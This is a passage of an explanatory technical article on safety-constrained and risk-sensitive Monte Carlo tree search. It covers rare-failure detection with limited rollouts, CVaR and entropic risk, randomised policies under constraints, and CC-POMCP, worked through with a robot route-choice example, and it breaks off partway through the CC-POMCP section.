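# Constrained and risk-sensitive Monte Carlo tree search with a limited number of rollouts

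## How does Monte Carlo tree search plan, and what does a safety constraint add?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a family of algorithms that choose actions by simulating their consequences. Before each move, the program plays out many random futures from the current state, stores the results in a tree, and takes the action with the best average result. MCTS became known through game-playing programs, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) lists chemical synthesis and scheduling as other applications.

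Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that an expectation weights outcomes only by how likely they are, so the policy with the best expected return may still occasionally end in catastrophe. Their example is surgical software that looks for the shortest path to an organ, where a short path can run too close to an artery. Researchers have therefore built variants of MCTS that keep an expected cost or a failure probability under a limit, and others that score actions by their bad outcomes instead of their average outcome. All of these variants work from a limited number of simulated futures, and an event with a 1 in 500 chance may not occur in any of them.

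### Decisions, simulators and a robot with two routes

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. It can be deterministic, or it can be randomised and draw each action from a probability distribution. The return is the sum of the rewards up to the horizon, the step at which planning stops, often with a discount on later rewards. In an ordinary MDP, the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

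Large problems have too many transition probabilities to write out in a table, but it is often possible to write a simulator. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) defines a generative model as a randomised algorithm that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. When the problem includes costs, the model also returns a cost. Such a model gives less information than the full table but more than real experience, because the program can return to any state and try again. A simulated crash also does no real damage.

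Kearns and colleagues also describe the style of planning that MCTS uses. The planner computes one action for the current state, executes it, observes the next state, and plans again, instead of working out a policy for every state in advance. They proved that a sampled look-ahead tree can yield near-optimal actions even when it covers a vanishing fraction of the possible futures. They explain that small samples may approximate the distribution of next states very poorly and still estimate its expectation well, and an ordinary MDP requires only the expectation. But a safety requirement often depends on the tail of the distribution, which small samples represent worst.

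A small example lets us compare planners with the right answer. A robot has to cross a site and can take a long route or a shortcut. The long route earns a reward of 5 and never ends in a crash. The shortcut earns 8, but with probability p = 0.002 the robot crashes and loses 100, for a return of −92. The mean return of the shortcut is 0.998 × 8 + 0.002 × (−92) = 7.8, well above the long route's 5.

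### The four phases of the search

A rollout is one simulated future, run from the current state through the search tree to the horizon, and n is the number of rollouts that the planner runs per decision. Each rollout passes through four phases. The first is selection: starting at the root of the tree, which stands for the current state, the program picks an action at each node, draws the next state from the generative model, and moves down until it reaches the edge of what it has explored. There it adds a new node, which is the expansion phase. Beyond that node the tree offers no guidance, so a simple default policy, such as picking actions at random, plays on to the horizon. (Many papers reserve the word "rollout" for this third phase alone, and some planners replace it with a neural network's estimate of the value.) In the last phase, the backup, the program goes back up the path it took.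 For each state s and action a on the path it raises the visit count N(s,a) by one and updates the stored average:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + (R − Q(s,a)) / N(s,a)

Here R is the return this rollout collected from that point on. The update computes only a running mean, so a node with Q = 7.8 looks the same whether every rollout returned 7.8 or 499 returned 8 and one returned −92.

Most of the intelligence sits in the selection phase. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed the rule that still defines the standard version, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). They treated every node as a separate multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must divide a number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. At state s, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

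Q(s,a) + 2C · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

Q(s,a) is the average return so far of the rollouts that took action a in state s, N(s) is the number of rollouts that have passed through s, N(s,a) is the number of those that then took a, and C is a positive constant that sets the weight of the second term. The average, which is a win rate in games, favours actions that have worked, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the exploitation term. The square root is the exploration term. It is large for actions with few visits and grows slowly for an action while the search takes other actions from s.

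Kocsis and Szepesvári assume returns between 0 and 1, so in the robot example the crash return of −92 becomes 0, the long route's 5 becomes 0.97, and a safe trip on the shortcut becomes 1. For a one-step problem their analysis allows C = 1/√2. If after 100 rollouts the search has tried the shortcut 60 times without a crash and the long route 40 times, the shortcut scores 1 + 0.39 and the long route 0.97 + 0.48. The next rollout therefore goes to the long route even though its average is lower. Because the scale has to include the crash loss, the everyday difference between the routes is only 0.03, and after 100 rollouts the exploration terms are still much larger than that. In the long run the search gives most of its rollouts to the action with the best mean, but Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the visits to every action keep growing at least in proportion to the logarithm of the total.

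When the rollouts run out, the program executes the action at the root with the highest average (some versions take the one with the most visits). The state that actually follows becomes the new root, and the search begins again. A limit on the cost or risk of an entire episode has to carry over from one search to the next, so the planner must track how much of the limit it has used.

Sometimes the system cannot observe its state directly, as when an aircraft has only noisy measurements of another aircraft's position. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the planner works with a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard conversion, which treats the belief as the state of a new MDP. Each simulated step draws a hidden state from the belief, simulates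 the action and an observation, and updates the belief to fit that observation. The four phases stay the same, but each step takes more computation because the program must update a distribution. In one of the paper's test problems, the program uses 500 sampled guesses at the true state for this update.

### Three ways to state a safety requirement

The oldest way to build safety into this model is to put costs beside the rewards and limit their expected sum. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the form that Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, give it, without the discounts, the task is to

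maximise E[sum of rewards] subject to E[sum of costs] ≤ Δ

where Δ is the threshold. The constraint restricts the total and not its spread. A fixed cost of 0.2 on every trip and a loss of 100 with probability 0.002 have the same expectation, so a CMDP treats them alike.

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure instead. The designer lists the combinations of state and action that count as failures, and the policy must satisfy

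P(a failure occurs at any step of the episode) ≤ Δ

The probability on the left, taken from the current state or belief onwards, is the policy's execution risk. Moss and colleagues argue that people find such limits natural to set, because industries such as aviation already state their requirements as target failure probabilities. Such a limit treats all failures equally, a scratch as much as a wreck, unless the designer defines the failure set carefully. If each failure has a cost of 1 and the first one ends the episode, as in the robot example, the expected cost equals the execution risk and the two kinds of constraint are equivalent.

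The remaining option is to leave out the limit and change what the planner maximises. A risk measure condenses the distribution of returns into one number that gives extra weight to the bad end. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes. For a return R,

CVaR_q(R) = (1/q) ∫₀^q VaR_u(R) du

where VaR_u(R), the value at risk, is the smallest number z for which the probability that R ≤ z is at least u. At q = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as q approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. (Papers that write a confidence level α for losses mean q = 1 − α; Godbout and Durand use α for q itself.)

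With q = 0.01, the worst hundredth of the shortcut's outcomes consists of the crashes, which have probability 0.002, and another 0.008 of safe trips. The CVaR is therefore (0.002 × (−92) + 0.008 × 8) / 0.01 = −12. The long route scores 5, so it is the better choice under CVaR. Godbout and Durand give an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the lowest mean return an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/q, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. At q = 0.01 the adversary can raise the crash probability from 0.002 to 0.2, which again gives a mean return of −12.

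The entropic risk measure uses an exponential instead of a cut-off. Santos and colleagues define it for a random cost Z, to be minimised, as

(1/β) ln E[exp(βZ)]

with β > 0. As β approaches 0 this becomes the expected cost, and as β grows the worst outcomes dominate. For the robot, the cost is the return with its sign reversed: −5 on the long route, and on the shortcut −8 or, after a crash, 92. At β = 0.1 the shortcut's expectation is 0.998 × e^(−0.8) + 0.002 × e^(9.2), or about 20.2. Its logarithm, divided by 0.1, is about 30. The long route scores −5, and since lower is better it wins again.

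These verdicts depend on the parameter as much as on the measure.

| Objective | Long route | Shortcut | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 5 | 7.8 | shortcut |
| CVaR, q = 0.1 | 5 | 6 | shortcut |
| CVaR, q = 0.01 | 5 | −12 | long route |
| Entropic risk of the cost, β = 0.01 | −5 | −7.7 | shortcut |
| Entropic risk of the cost, β = 0.1 | −5 | 30.1 | long route |

The preference switches at q ≈ 0.067 under CVaR and at β ≈ 0.042 under entropic risk. The CVaR threshold means that anyone who cares about the worst 6 per cent of trips or fewer should go the long way. The value of β has no such plain meaning, which *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) lists as a weakness of the entropic measure, along with its dependence on the scale of the rewards. If the robot's designer counted rewards in units ten times larger (0.5, 0.8 and a loss of 10) and kept β at 0.1,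 the preferred route under entropic risk would change to the shortcut, while the preferred route under CVaR would stay the same.

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) reports that practitioners often prefer measures like CVaR for such reasons, but notes that the entropic measure has the advantage that a planner can compute it backwards, one step at a time, much as it computes a mean. CVaR does not break down so simply. In problems with several steps, it therefore matters whether a planner applies CVaR once to the total return of the episode (static CVaR) or again at every step (nested CVaR). The two are the same for the robot, which makes only one decision.

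### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Now suppose the robot's operator limits the probability of a crash to Δ = 0.001 and removes the loss of 100 from the reward, because the limit already accounts for crashes. The shortcut breaks the limit because its crash probability is 0.002. A deterministic policy must therefore take the long route, which earns 5 and uses none of the permitted risk.

A randomised policy can do better. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability x, its expected reward is 5 + 3x and its crash probability is 0.002x. The limit allows x up to 0.5, so the best policy is to take the shortcut half the time, for an average reward of 6.5.

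An ordinary MDP never requires a randomised policy, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites Altman's 1999 work on constrained MDPs for the result that this is no longer guaranteed once there are constraints. The optimal policy then randomises in at most as many states as there are constraints, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a text on stochastic approximation.

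The best policy can also depend on where the process is likely to start, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with two states, left and right, and two reward functions, one to maximise and one whose average must not fall below zero. Only the first step counts. An agent on the left can stay there and earn zero on both rewards, or move right and earn +1 on the objective and −1 on the constrained reward. An agent on the right earns +1 on both. Under the post's formula, an agent on the left should stay there with probability 2/3 if it starts there three times in four, and with probability 8/9 if it starts there nine times in ten. According to the post, a deterministic policy can lose as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst.

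Allowing randomised policies also has a computational advantage. Linear programming can determine whether any such policy meets a set of constraints, whereas the same problem restricted to deterministic policies is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known for it.

The same post concedes that it is hard to get people to accept coin-tossing. A seeded random number generator makes the choices reproducible, but they remain hard to explain or take responsibility for. The robot's policy meets the limit of 0.001 only if the risk is counted before the toss. On half of its trips, the robot then drives a route with twice that risk, and an investigator looking into a crash would find that a random number had selected the route. An operator who cannot accept this has to require every action to meet the limit by itself, which lowers the expected reward by 1.5 units per trip. Some planners do not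 offer the operator this choice. Kurečka and colleagues note that ConstrainedZero returns deterministic policies, whereas their own method mixes two actions where necessary.

### Why a crash penalty cannot replace a limit

Keeping the ordinary search and subtracting a penalty L from the reward for each crash would be simpler, but no value of L singles out the right policy, the fair coin. The shortcut would score 8 − 0.002L and the long route 5, so the two are equal at L = 1,500. Below that value the planner always takes the shortcut and crashes at twice the permitted rate, and above it the planner always takes the long route and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 1,500 every policy scores 5, so the fair coin scores no better than always taking the shortcut.

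The break-even penalty also doesn't depend on the limit. If the operator halves Δ to 0.0005, the best policy takes the shortcut a quarter of the time, but the planner still switches between always and never taking it at L = 1,500. In constrained optimisation, this penalty per crash is called the Lagrange multiplier, λ. Even with the correct λ, the best policy is only one of several that tie for the highest score.

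Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a problem without a catastrophe. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability in every state solves the problem exactly, but no fixed weighting of the three goals guarantees that a learning algorithm finds that policy. Planners that use λ have to keep adjusting it as they search, or mix actions explicitly.

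Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in deep learning on practical grounds. In one example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be set to zero, and it took seven complete training runs to find a penalty that met this requirement without overshooting it. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, while anyone can see that a stated limit has gone from 0.001 to 0.002.

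Moss and colleagues compared the two approaches in a tree search. In their benchmark, an agent must find its position on a line from noisy observations and stop at the origin; stopping anywhere else is a failure. BetaZero, the version with a penalty, had to be run with a range of penalties from 10 to 1,000 to find its possible trade-offs between reward and failure. ConstrainedZero used a single failure limit of 0.01 and achieved a better trade-off than BetaZero did at any penalty tested, with a measured failure rate of 0.01. That rate reflects one failure in 100 episodes, which would also be consistent with a true rate several times higher, so the evidence that the limit is more convenient is stronger than the evidence that it is safer.

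Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties as a correct way to express preferences that can be traded against others. If a crash costs the robot's owner 100 and does no other harm, 100 is the right penalty to subtract, and the robot should take the shortcut every time.

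## How many rollouts does it take to see a rare catastrophe?

A planner that has only a generative model can discover that the shortcut may end in a crash only when one of its rollouts crashes. Threshold UCT (Kurečka et al.), for example, estimates unknown transition probabilities from the frequencies observed during the search. A crash that no rollout has produced therefore has probability zero in every later calculation. A planner with the true probabilities could use the crash probability of 0.002 in the same formulas from the start.

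### The chance that a crash appears at all

Each simulated trip over the shortcut is safe with probability 1 − p. If N trips are independent, all of them are safe with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of seeing at least one crash is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each rollout on the shortcut crashes with probability p = 0.002, the probability that N = 400 rollouts include no crash is 0.998^400 = 0.449. Even with 500 rollouts, which produce one crash on average, that probability is 0.37.

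To find the number of samples that gives a 95 per cent chance of detection, set (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

N ≈ 3/p

For the shortcut, this comes to 1,500 rollouts (the exact answer is 1,497). Raising the chance of detection to 99 per cent increases the number only to about 2,300. The rarity of the crash matters much more, since a crash with a probability of one in a million needs three million rollouts.

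In Kurečka and colleagues' experiments, three constrained planners averaged between about 78 and 7,000 simulations per decision, depending on the planner, the task and the time limit. If the robot's planner ran 78 rollouts, all of them over the shortcut, there would be a 14 per cent chance that at least one crashed. The traps in the experiments were easier to detect than the robot's crash, because they destroyed the agent with probability 0.02 on large maps and 0.2 or 0.5 on small ones. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting a trap, 150 visits to it were enough on the large maps, and 15 or fewer on the small ones.

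### What a clean record proves

Suppose that 400 rollouts have gone over the shortcut and none has crashed. The same equation, solved for p instead of N, gives the largest crash probability that is still compatible with this record at the 95 per cent level:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. At N = 400 the bound is 0.0075, almost four times the shortcut's true crash probability.

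The bound falls to the robot's limit of 0.001 after 3,000 rollouts without a crash. Many acceptable routes would fail that test. A route with a crash probability of 0.0005, half the limit, gets through 3,000 rollouts without a crash only 22 per cent of the time.

The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, when the old agent was known to cause one in about 0.15 per cent. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8 per cent for the new agent, while the observed frequency is zero. They doubt that either number is the right one for choosing between the agents, and propose a Bayesian estimate instead. It starts from a prior belief worth a failures in a + b trials, and after N trials without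 a failure the expected failure probability is

a / (a + b + N)

With no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on a. After 400 clean rollouts, the shortcut's expected crash probability is 0.0025 with a uniform prior (a = b = 1), 0.0012 with the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), and zero with a = b = 0. Statisticians use all three priors to represent a lack of prior knowledge, yet a planner with a limit of 0.001 would reject the shortcut under the first two and allow it under the third. Winkler and colleagues conclude that the prior should contain real knowledge. For a planner, this could come from accident records or from simulations run before deployment. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) consider the cost estimates made during a tree search too variable, and in *C-MCTS* they use simulations run before deployment instead.

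Winkler and colleagues also warn that a high bound isn't always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8 per cent, while using the expected rate put it at 5.3 per cent. A planner can make a similar mistake if it assigns a risk of 3/N to every action without a failure, because this penalises whichever action it has sampled least. The long route, with 30 rollouts and no failures, would get a risk of 0.1, while the shortcut, with 370, would get 0.008.

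### Estimates that move in steps

An observed frequency from N rollouts can only be a multiple of 1/N, so with 400 rollouts the possible estimates are 0, 0.0025, 0.005 and so on. The shortcut's estimate is zero in 45 per cent of searches, 0.0025 in 36 per cent, and 0.005 or more in 19 per cent.

The limit of 0.001 lies between the first two steps, so checking whether the estimate is at most 0.001 is the same as checking that no rollout has crashed. A limit of 0.0001 or 0.002 would lead to the same decisions. The check accepts the shortcut, which breaks the limit, 45 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent of the time it rejects the route with a crash probability of 0.0005, which meets the limit.

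According to *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), the standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(Np). At N = 400 this is 1.1, so the typical error is larger than p itself. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would take 50,000 rollouts, which is why the paper samples from a distribution in which failures are more common.

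The estimated mean return is much less sensitive to a few crashes than the estimated CVaR. One crash in 400 rollouts lowers the shortcut's average from 8 to 7.75, and it would take 13 crashes to push it below the long route's 5. The CVaR estimate at q = 0.01 is the average of the four worst outcomes out of 400. It is 8 if no rollout has crashed, −17 after one crash and −42 after two, so it cannot equal the true value of −12. A single crash is enough to make the long route look better.

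### How the tree dilutes samples

In these calculations every rollout went straight to the hazard. In a deeper tree most of them go elsewhere. Suppose the robot can choose among five actions at each step, and the crash of probability 0.002 lies behind one particular sequence of four choices. There are 5^4 = 625 such sequences. A search that picks actions uniformly follows the dangerous one in one rollout out of 625 and crashes in one out of 312,500. By the 3/p rule, 95 per cent detection now takes about 940,000 rollouts. With b actions per step and a sequence of d choices, the number is

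3 · b^d / p

so a sequence of ten choices would need about 15 billion. With 400 rollouts, about half of all searches never complete the four-step sequence even once, and only about one search in 800 sees the crash. Chance events dilute the samples further. If the crash also requires a forklift that crosses the robot's path in one run out of ten, the search needs ten times as many rollouts.

Aviation researchers ran into this problem when they looked for near mid-air collisions in simulated encounters between two aircraft. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), plain random simulation found none at any of the computing times tried, with 100 encounters for each. A tree search that steered towards collisions found more the longer it ran.

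Some of this dilution is harmless because the robot replans after every step. Once it has made three of the four choices, the crash is one action away, and 1,500 rollouts of that action are enough. Dilution is a problem when a sequence leaves no safe way out once the robot has begun it. The robot then takes on the risk with its first decision, when it has the fewest samples of the hazard.

Chess has many positions of this kind. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, define a soft trap as a position in which one wrong move gives the opponent a guaranteed way to gain a significant advantage. In 52 per cent of the 50 grandmaster games they analysed, conventional searches to depth two and depth eight gave significantly different values for the best move in at least one position. In artificial game trees, they found that the time UCT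 takes to find a winning strategy grows exponentially with the depth of the critical choices. They attribute some of this growth to the opponent, who keeps switching replies, so the result doesn't apply directly to a robot that faces only chance.

### Uneven visits under UCT

Because UCT favours actions with good average returns, it samples a hazard on a path the robot is likely to take far more often than uniform sampling would. In the robot example the effect is weak at first. With Kocsis and Szepesvári's scaling and constant, the shortcut receives about 224 of the first 400 rollouts if none of them crashes. The planner then has a 64 per cent chance of missing the crash, compared with 45 per cent if all 400 rollouts took the shortcut. Detecting the crash with 95 per cent probability requires 1,500 rollouts through the shortcut, which takes about 2,400 rollouts in total.

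Visits to an action that looks bad grow only in proportion to the logarithm of total visits, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. Kurečka and colleagues use this slow growth in their convergence proof. As the number of rollouts goes to infinity, the search visits every possible history infinitely often, and the estimated transition probabilities approach the true ones. The proof does not establish how many rollouts this takes.

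Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, gave an example in which tree search needs far more rollouts than any computer could run. The rewards are deterministic, and the best one lies at the end of a path of D choices. At every step along the path, the wrong action looks better until a rollout has reached the end. To find the best reward, UCT needs a number of rollouts that grows like D − 1 nested exponentials. A variant with more exploration needs fewer, but still at least 10^156,837 for D = 20.

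The example is contrived, and if the hidden outcome were a crash, a robot that follows the same averages would rarely reach it either. The danger is greater when a planner searches by one criterion and chooses its action by another. A search guided by reward may rarely try a low-reward action, and a final choice guided by cost may then select that action because its few rollouts happened to be safe.

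Estimates of the crash probability can also get stuck too high. Suppose the designer sets the exploration bonus to suit ordinary trips, at 5 · √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)) in unscaled reward units, and the first rollout over the shortcut crashes. The shortcut's average is then −92, and its score will not exceed the long route's 5 until the square root reaches 19.4, which takes more than 10^163 rollouts. If the crash comes on the tenth visit, after nine safe trips, the average is −2 and the search still needs more than 300 million rollouts before it tries the shortcut again. Until then, the estimated crash probability stays at 0.1, fifty times the true value. About one search in fifty has a crash in its first ten visits to the shortcut. With the larger bonus from Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis, the search returns to the shortcut after a handful of rollouts, but it samples both routes almost equally.

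This example is one case of a general bias. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the average reward of every option tends to be too low when the sampling rule favours options that have done well so far. The rule samples an option more after lucky early results, which brings its average back down towards the truth, but samples it less after unlucky ones, so the low average remains. In their simulations with a UCT-type rule, the bias soon disappeared for the best option but could last a long time for the others.

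Their smallest example shows what this does to a crash estimate. The search samples both routes once, then gives a third rollout to the route with the better safety record, or to the shortcut if there is a tie. The shortcut's estimated crash probability averages 0.003, although the true value is 0.002, because a few searches see a crash and stop sampling the shortcut. Yet in 99.6 per cent of searches the estimate is zero, which is too low.

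Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for the bias of an option's average:

bias = − Cov(average, number of visits) / E[number of visits]

The formula also holds for crash frequencies. Crashes lower the return and so reduce visits, which makes the covariance negative and the bias positive.

Picking the action that looks best introduces an opposite bias. If five routes each have a crash probability of 0.002 and the planner samples each 400 times, at least one route will show no crashes in 95 per cent of searches. A planner that picks the route with the fewest observed crashes will then choose such a route and estimate its risk at zero. Shin and colleagues show that the net bias from sampling and choosing can be positive or negative. For one algorithm that searches for the best option and stops when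 it is confident enough, they proved that the chosen option's average is always too high in expectation.

### The risk left after rejecting every action that failed

At these sample sizes, the limit of 0.001 amounts to a simple rule: reject every action whose simulations showed a failure. Suppose there is one risky action, the planner samples it N times independently, and a safe alternative exists. The robot executes the risky action only if all N samples were safe, which has probability (1 − p)^N, and the action then fails with probability p. The executed risk per decision is therefore at most

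p(1 − p)^N

It equals this value if the planner always chooses the risky action when no rollout of that action has ended in catastrophe. For the shortcut at N = 400, it is 0.002 × 0.449 = 0.0009.

The planner doesn't know p, so the useful number is the worst case. Very small values of p do little harm, and large ones rarely survive the sampling. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p) − Np = 0, so the maximum is at p = 1/(N + 1). In *The Missing Mass Problem*, Berend and Kontorovich (2011) prove that the value there is always below

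1/(eN)

where e ≈ 2.718. At N = 400 the worst crash probability is about 0.0025, close to the shortcut's, and the bound is again 0.0009.

| Samples of the shortcut | Chance of seeing a crash | 95% upper bound on p if none crashes | Executed risk, shortcut | Executed risk, worst p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.0016 | 0.0037 |
| 400 | 55% | 0.0075 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 1,500 | 95% | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 |
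| 5,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0006 | 0.00000009 | 0.00007 |

For any fixed p, the executed risk falls exponentially with N. The worst-case risk over all p falls only in proportion to 1/N, because the hazard that poses the most risk becomes rarer as N grows. Reducing the worst-case risk to one in a million per decision takes about 370,000 samples.

At N = 400 the rule keeps the executed risk below the limit of 0.001, even though the shortcut exceeds that limit and 400 samples are too few to show that a route meets it. The simulation results vary at random, so the rule chooses between routes at random, as the randomised policy does with a coin. The robot takes the shortcut 45 per cent of the time, close to the optimal 50 per cent. If crashes count only towards the risk limit and don't reduce the reward, the average reward is 6.35, compared with the best possible 6.5. This is partly luck, since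 the same rule would break the limit with 100 samples. The objection to the coin also applies here, because the risk is still 0.002 whenever the robot takes the shortcut.

When several actions are risky, their bounds add up. The robot can fail through an action only if that action had no failures in its rollouts and then fails when executed, so for K risky actions with N samples each, the executed risk is at most K/(eN). Sharing a fixed budget among the actions raises the bound further. If 400 rollouts are divided equally among five risky actions, each gets 80 and the bound is 0.023, twenty-five times the bound for a single action given all 400. The sum is somewhat pessimistic because the robot executes only one action. For example, if five routes each crash with probability 0.02, the actual risk is 0.013.

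Berend and Kontorovich study the missing mass, the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample. This matters for a planner that repairs an action instead of rejecting it, for example by adding a rule against each obstacle that a simulated robot has hit. If there are h separate hazards, the expected total probability of those still unseen after N rollouts is at most h/(eN), and it can be as high as about 0.3h/N. The planner can estimate this probability without knowing h by dividing the number of hazards seen exactly once by N. If three hazards have each occurred once in 400 rollouts, the estimate is 0.0075. The bounds above apply to the average over many searches; *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) derives bounds that hold with high probability in a single search.

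Risk adds up over repeated decisions in the same way. Over T decisions, each with one risky action and N new samples, the chance of a failure is at most T/(eN), whether or not the decisions are independent. For 100 decisions at N = 400, the bound is 9 per cent. To guarantee a total risk of 0.001 or less over the episode, the planner would need about 37,000 samples per decision. These figures are for the worst case, in which every decision has a hazard rare enough for the samples to miss but common enough to add substantial risk. An environment with few dangerous moments would be much safer.

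### Where adaptive sampling breaks the derivation

The derivation assumes N is fixed in advance. Under UCT, each action's visit count depends on the rollout results, and the total number of rollouts cannot be substituted for it. In the robot example, only 224 of 400 rollouts take the shortcut when none of them crashes. The executed risk is then 0.002 × 0.998^224 = 0.0013, which is above the limit.

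The problem gets worse with more actions, because the actions the search has tried least are the most likely to have no recorded failures. If every well-explored action has had at least one failure, the rule selects an action with perhaps five visits, for which the worst-case risk is 1/(5e), or about 7 per cent.

Requiring a minimum number of visits fixes this part of the argument. Shin and colleagues describe adaptive sampling with an imaginary table that has one column per action, filled with random results before the search begins. The search affects only how many entries are read from each column. If the planner may execute an action only after at least m visits, the action can have a clean record only if the first m entries in its column are safe. The probability that they are all safe is (1 − p)^m, however the search distributes its rollouts, so the risk is at most K/(em) for K risky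 actions. With five risky actions and a limit of 0.001, m has to be about 1,840, which requires about 9,200 rollouts per decision across the five actions.

The table applies only if each action has a fixed distribution of results. In a tree with several steps, that distribution changes during the search, because the rollouts through an action depend on later choices that the search keeps revising. Coquelin and Munos point out that UCT's confidence bounds are not true upper bounds for this reason. The p in the derivation is a mixture of the failure probabilities of all the behaviours that the search tried after the action, including the random default policy beyond the edge of the tree. A poor default policy may crash where the robot would not, which leads the planner to reject a safe action. The planner can also underestimate the risk if the robot goes on to follow a path that only a few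 of the rollouts took, because the lack of failures in the other rollouts is no evidence about that path. To apply the bound to the robot's actual risk, the planner would have to fix the policy it intends to follow and draw new rollouts from that policy alone.

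## How do planners keep expected cost within a budget?

Blocking every action whose estimated cost exceeds the budget works badly in a tree with several steps. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced CC-POMCP (cost-constrained partially observable Monte Carlo planning), a tree search for constrained problems that needs only a simulator. For comparison, Lee and colleagues built a simpler planner that searches for reward and blocks any action whose average cost so far exceeds the budget. On the smallest map of a simulated Mars rover task with a budget of 1, the simpler planner averaged a cost of 12.74, and CC-POMCP averaged 0.79. Lee and colleagues explain that the early rollouts exceeded the budget for almost every action. With every action blocked, the simpler planner chose at random.

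Three other designs make better use of the cost estimates. CC-POMCP learns how heavily to penalize cost during the search. RAMCP does not use cost until the rollouts are finished, and then solves a linear program. Threshold UCT records at every node how much reward is achievable at each level of cost.

### A price that changes during the search

No fixed crash penalty can replace a limit, but a planner can adjust the penalty as it searches. CC-POMCP stores two averages for each action, Q_R for reward and Q_C for cost, and at every node it picks the action with the highest value of

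Q_R(s,a) − λ · Q_C(s,a) + κ · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

where λ is the current price of a unit of cost and κ sets the amount of exploration. After each rollout, the planner finds the root action a with the best score at the current price, leaving out the exploration term, and updates the price:

λ ← λ + α_n (Q_C(root,a) − Δ)

The weight on cost rises when action a's cost is above the budget Δ and falls when it is below. The step size α_n of these updates shrinks as the number of rollouts n grows.

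To see why this works, take the highest score any policy can reach at a given λ and add λΔ. Lee and colleagues prove that this sum is a convex function of λ, and that its minimum equals the best reward attainable within the budget. For the robot with a crash limit of 0.001 and no crash loss in the reward, the function is

max(5, 8 − 0.002λ) + 0.001λ

The dual function starts at 8 for λ = 0, falls to 6.5 at λ = 1,500 and then rises again. Its minimum, 6.5, is the average reward of the fair coin. The sign of Q_C − Δ shows whether the current λ is below or above the value that gives this minimum.

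The planner also keeps λ between 0 and an upper bound,

(R_max − R_min) / (τ(1 − γ))

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step, γ is the discount factor, and τ is the margin by which some policy stays under the budget. The robot makes only one decision, so γ can be 0. The long route stays 0.001 under the limit, which gives an upper bound of 3/0.001 = 3,000.

At the correct weight on cost, the two routes have the same score, so the planner needs a rule for mixing them. CC-POMCP collects all root actions whose scores are within a small margin of the best score, and this margin shrinks as the actions' visit counts grow. It then chooses among them at random, with probabilities that make their average estimated cost equal to the limit Δ, or as close to it as possible. If the routes have estimated costs of 0 and 0.002 and Δ is 0.001, each gets probability 0.5.

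Lee and colleagues tested several budgets in the video game Pong, where the planner incurred a cost for moving its paddle away from the centre. With budgets of 100, 50 and 30, the average costs were 99.9, 50.0 and 30.4. With a budget of 50, the planner still won by about 21 points to 3. With the tightest budget, 20, it lost almost every point and its average cost was 25.4, which is 27% over the limit.

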